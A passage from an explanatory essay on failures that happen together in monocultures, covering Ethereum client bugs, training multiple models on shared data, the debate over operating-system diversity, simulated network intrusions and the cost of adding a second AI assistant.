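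Eight days later, Lighthouse's share may have been above 56%, up from 43% in October. Offchain Labs attributes the increase to the incident, although differences in measurement could account for some of it. Operators who switch from a faulty client to the most popular one protect themselves from a repeat of the same bug but make the whole network more vulnerable to a bug in that client.

An earlier failure shows that separately written clients can have the same weakness. In May 2023, old votes overwhelmed both Prysm and Teku. Prysm had only about a third of the network, but participation fell to 30.7%, and no blocks became final for about an hour. Lighthouse kept working because its developers had chosen to discard such votes. Offchain Labs concedes that this worked better in the circumstances, but says it could have made matters worse if the network had split into many competing versions.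 Different inputs were therefore hard for the two designs, which is the goal of enforced diversity.

### One wrong setting in three clients

The worst recent failure was on Holesky, a test network where developers try out upgrades. On February 24, 2025, the clients Geth, Nethermind and Besu all accepted the same invalid block. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* traces this to a wrong setting for the address of the contract that receives validators' deposits. More than two-thirds of the network used one of these three clients, so most validators voted for the invalid block. Holesky did not finalise blocks again until March 10, according to CryptoSlate's *Holesky testnet revival bolsters Ethereum’s Pectra upgrade mission*.

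EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* reports that the three teams had entered two different wrong addresses. Some clients had an address of all zeros, and others had the main network's address. Either mistake made a client accept the block. The other two execution clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected it.

Separate code offered little protection here because every team had to supply the same network-specific setting. Geth, Nethermind and Besu had a combined 95% share of the main network in October 2025. The five execution clients have an effective number of 2.9 at order 2 if each counts as a separate kind, but 1.1 if the three that failed together count as one.

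Voluntary choices have not produced an even spread of clients, so *Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (Ron, He and Monperrus, 2024) proposes higher rewards for validators that run less common clients. Operators could lie to collect the money, so each validator must prove which client it runs, using either secure hardware or a cryptographic proof. In a small test network where every simulated operator maximised its rewards, the clients' shares became nearly equal, but real operators also consider reliability and the work of switching. The scheme also rewards running a less common client whether or not it fails independently of the others, so it would have counted the three clients that failed on Holesky as three different ones.

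### Training several models on one dataset

Lenders or employers might want variety but have only one set of past cases to learn from. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether several models trained on the same data can avoid all being wrong about the same person. They find that this depends on where the errors come from.

Training usually involves random choices, such as a model's starting weights. If a mistake about someone depends on those choices, training again on the same data may correct it. If it happens because the data are unrepresentative, training again will probably repeat it. Suppose that in both cases a single model has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant:

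| Cause of the error | One model | Five models, same data | Five models, separate datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices in training | 20% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| An unrepresentative dataset | 20% | 20% | 0.03% |

The 0.03% figures are 0.2⁵. In the second row, an unlucky dataset causes all five models trained on it to err, so the applicant gains nothing by applying to more lenders.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a rare group of qualified people. Let p be the group's share of the population and n the size of an ordinary dataset. If the lenders collect t times as much data, the chance that nobody from the group is in it is

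(1 − p)^(tn).

Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of applicants and the dataset has 1,000 people. The chance that the dataset includes nobody from the group is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If it includes nobody, every model may reject qualified members of the group, because nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. The chance falls to 14% with 2,000 people and to 1% with about 4,600. Training more models on the same data doesn't reduce it.

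Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every learning method needs more data to make it less likely that all the models are wrong about someone. To reduce that probability to γ, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ). This assumes that the data are a random sample. Lenders who know which group is missing could deliberately collect cases from it and might need far fewer. Random sampling, however, can pick up groups nobody has thought to look for.

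There is also a guarantee for errors that come from random choices. It applies to methods that are pointwise replicable, which means that if the random choices stay the same, training on a different sample rarely changes the prediction about a given person. Let ρ be the largest probability of such a change, and let q be the chance that one model is wrong about the person. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets,

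P(all k models are wrong) ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k.

For example, if q is 10% and ρ is 1%, then on at least 90% of datasets the probability that five models are all wrong is at most 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Stability helps to produce variety because, if changing the data rarely changes the prediction, most errors must come from the random choices, which can be different in every run.

Methods this stable need a great deal of data, so it is usually more practical to collect enough to give each model its own sample. Even with a fixed amount of data, splitting it between two models can make them fail together less often than two copies of one model trained on all of it, although each model is likely to be less accurate. This result assumes that the type of model used could represent the correct rule perfectly. Splitting the data does not help the rare group, because people missing from the whole dataset are missing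 from both halves.

A shared base model is another source of common errors. Suppose that, after fine-tuning, half of all possible base models have a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular applicant, and the other half never wrongly reject that applicant. A single lender's model then has a 20% chance of rejecting the applicant. If five lenders separately fine-tune the same base model, the chance that all five reject the applicant is 0.5 × 0.4⁵, or 0.5%. If each starts from a different base model, the chance is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. This agrees with the reward-model experiments, in which separate pretraining helped more than separate fine-tuning.

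### The case against diversifying

A company that adds a second operating system must find, test and install security updates for both. The analyst firm RedMonk (2003) raised this objection within weeks of the report on Microsoft. It agreed that variety might make a company less vulnerable to a single enormous failure, but argued that good patching could reduce that risk too.

Schneier, who had signed the report, later made several arguments against relying on diversity. Running two systems costs less than twice as much as running one, but it requires more expertise. He argues that one operating system set up by experts is far more secure than two set up by people who know each less well. He also considers two kinds little better than one, and compares them with South America's potatoes, whose diversity comes from hundreds of varieties. Computers with the same software also already differ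 in their firewalls, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible targets, or at most about 1%.

The most detailed case against variety comes from a workshop held in 2007, when the US Air Force planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider's report on it, written with Kenneth Birman, divides attacks into three classes:

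| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of identical machines | Effect of varied machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Fewer mistakes, because experts can check one setup carefully | More setups in which to make mistakes |
| Technology | Flaws in the software | One attack works on every machine | Each attack works on fewer machines |
| Trust | Machines that trust others on the same network | Fewer kinds of flaw to use as a way in | More ways in, and one is enough |

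Suppose each of 1,000 machines has its own setup, with a 1% chance of a mistake that lets an intruder in. At least one machine is then almost certain to be vulnerable. If all 1,000 share one setup with the same 1% chance of a mistake, there is a 99% chance that none is vulnerable and a 1% chance that all are. The average number of vulnerable machines is ten in both cases. But if the machines trust one another, one vulnerable machine can expose the whole network, so the identical machines are much safer. Checking the shared setup carefully would make them safer still.

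The workshop concluded that the Air Force should go ahead because configuration attacks were probably the most common. It expected attackers to turn to software flaws once configuration attacks became harder, so it also recommended random memory layouts and less trust between machines. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, call a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

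That conclusion depends on how common each class of attack is. The participants had no data on this, though they suspected that the National Security Agency did. They were also considering attacks rather than accidents, and random memory layout does not protect against a faulty update that every machine receives at once.

### A simulated attack on 2,003 computers

Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated an intruder moving through a company network with ten groups of 200 computers and three servers. They varied the number of versions of each program and how likely each version was to have a flaw, then measured the share of applications that the intruder took over.

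Replacing half of the computers' operating systems with one that was twice as likely to have a flaw raised that share from 37% to 45%. Replacing half of the browsers with one that was half as likely to have a flaw lowered it from 41% to 39%.

They also compared a network running one version of each program with a network running ten. If all versions were equally likely to have a flaw and the intruder could exploit the same fraction of flaws in both networks, variety spread out the damage but barely changed the average, as with the three systems near the start. With ten versions, the damage grew gradually as the intruder gained more exploits, instead of in sudden jumps.

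When each of the ten versions had a 20% chance of a flaw and the single version had a 10% chance, the varied network suffered 1.5 times as much damage as the single-version network. In another comparison, the varied software had a 10% chance of a flaw and the single version had a 20% chance, and the varied network suffered 39% less damage. This is weak evidence for variety itself, because the intruder in this comparison could exploit every flaw, so the improvement probably came from the better software.

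Variety did help when the intruder had a fixed number of exploits. With two exploits per program and a 20% chance of a flaw, increasing the number of versions to ten made little difference, since only about two of the ten had flaws and the intruder could exploit both. With 100 versions, about 20 had flaws and the intruder could still exploit only two. The benefit grew more slowly beyond about 60 versions, and few organisations could afford to write and maintain that many separately.

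The researchers invented the network's structure and the probabilities, and did not model defenders who respond during an attack. The results are therefore better evidence of when variety can fail to help than of how much it would help a real company.

### Whether a second system is worth adding

Suppose a bank's assistant is wrong on 1% of questions, and the bank can add a second assistant that is wrong on 3%. Both are wrong on 0.2% of questions, compared with 0.03% if they failed independently. At least one is wrong on 3.8% (1% + 3% − 0.2%), and exactly one is wrong on 3.6%.

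The effect depends on how the bank uses the second assistant:

| Arrangement | Measure | First assistant only | Both assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm follows only if both fail | Chance of harm | 1% | 0.2% |
| Harm follows if either fails | Chance of harm | 1% | 3.8% |
| Each serves half of the customers | Average share of customers affected | 1% | 2% |

In the first row, adding the second assistant reduces harm fivefold. In the second row, it makes harm almost four times as likely, so the bank should not add it even if it is free. This row would apply if a failure meant leaking a customer's data and both assistants had access to that data.

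For the first row, suppose staff step in whenever the assistants disagree and always find the right answer. If both assistants are wrong, they give the same answer and nobody notices. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer that reaches a customer, P the cost of resolving a disagreement, and C the cost per question of running the second assistant. The average cost per question is 0.01L with one assistant and 0.002L + 0.036P + C with two. The second is worth adding if

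L > 4.5P + 125C.

If resolving a disagreement costs $2 and running the second assistant costs 10 cents per question, the second assistant saves money only when L, the cost of a wrong answer, is above $21.50. When a wrong answer costs $50, the average cost per question is 50 cents with one assistant and 27.2 cents with two. When a wrong answer costs $10, the averages are 10 cents and 19.2 cents. The bank could therefore use the second assistant only for questions where mistakes are expensive.

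Schneier's argument is a reason to also consider spending the money on improving the first assistant. If each mistake costs $50, spending an extra 10 cents per question this way would be the better choice if it brought the error rate below about 0.34%.

For the third row, suppose a failure means an outage, and each assistant serves half of the customers, who cannot switch. Adding the second assistant doubles the average number of customers affected, but reduces the chance that everyone loses service at once from 1% to 0.2%. Even if the second assistant costs nothing to run, adding it is worthwhile only if an outage for everyone is more than 4.5 times as bad as an outage for half. If harm grows with the square of the number affected, an outage for everyone is only four times as bad, which isn't enough. Ethereum's losses can rise much more steeply, because a bug in 30% of validators costs some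 income, while a bug in 70% can finalise an incorrect ledger.

These results depend on the joint failure rate, which is hard to measure. If the bank estimated it by asking 1,000 questions, the 0.2% means both assistants were wrong on two of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. Suppose the two separate error rates are accurate and each mistake costs $50. At the top of that interval, two assistants would cost 51 cents per question, slightly more than one assistant would. If the bank asked 10,000 questions and both assistants were wrong on 20, the interval would be 0.12% to 0.31%. Two assistants would then cost at most about 32 cents per question, so the bank could add the second one with some confidence.
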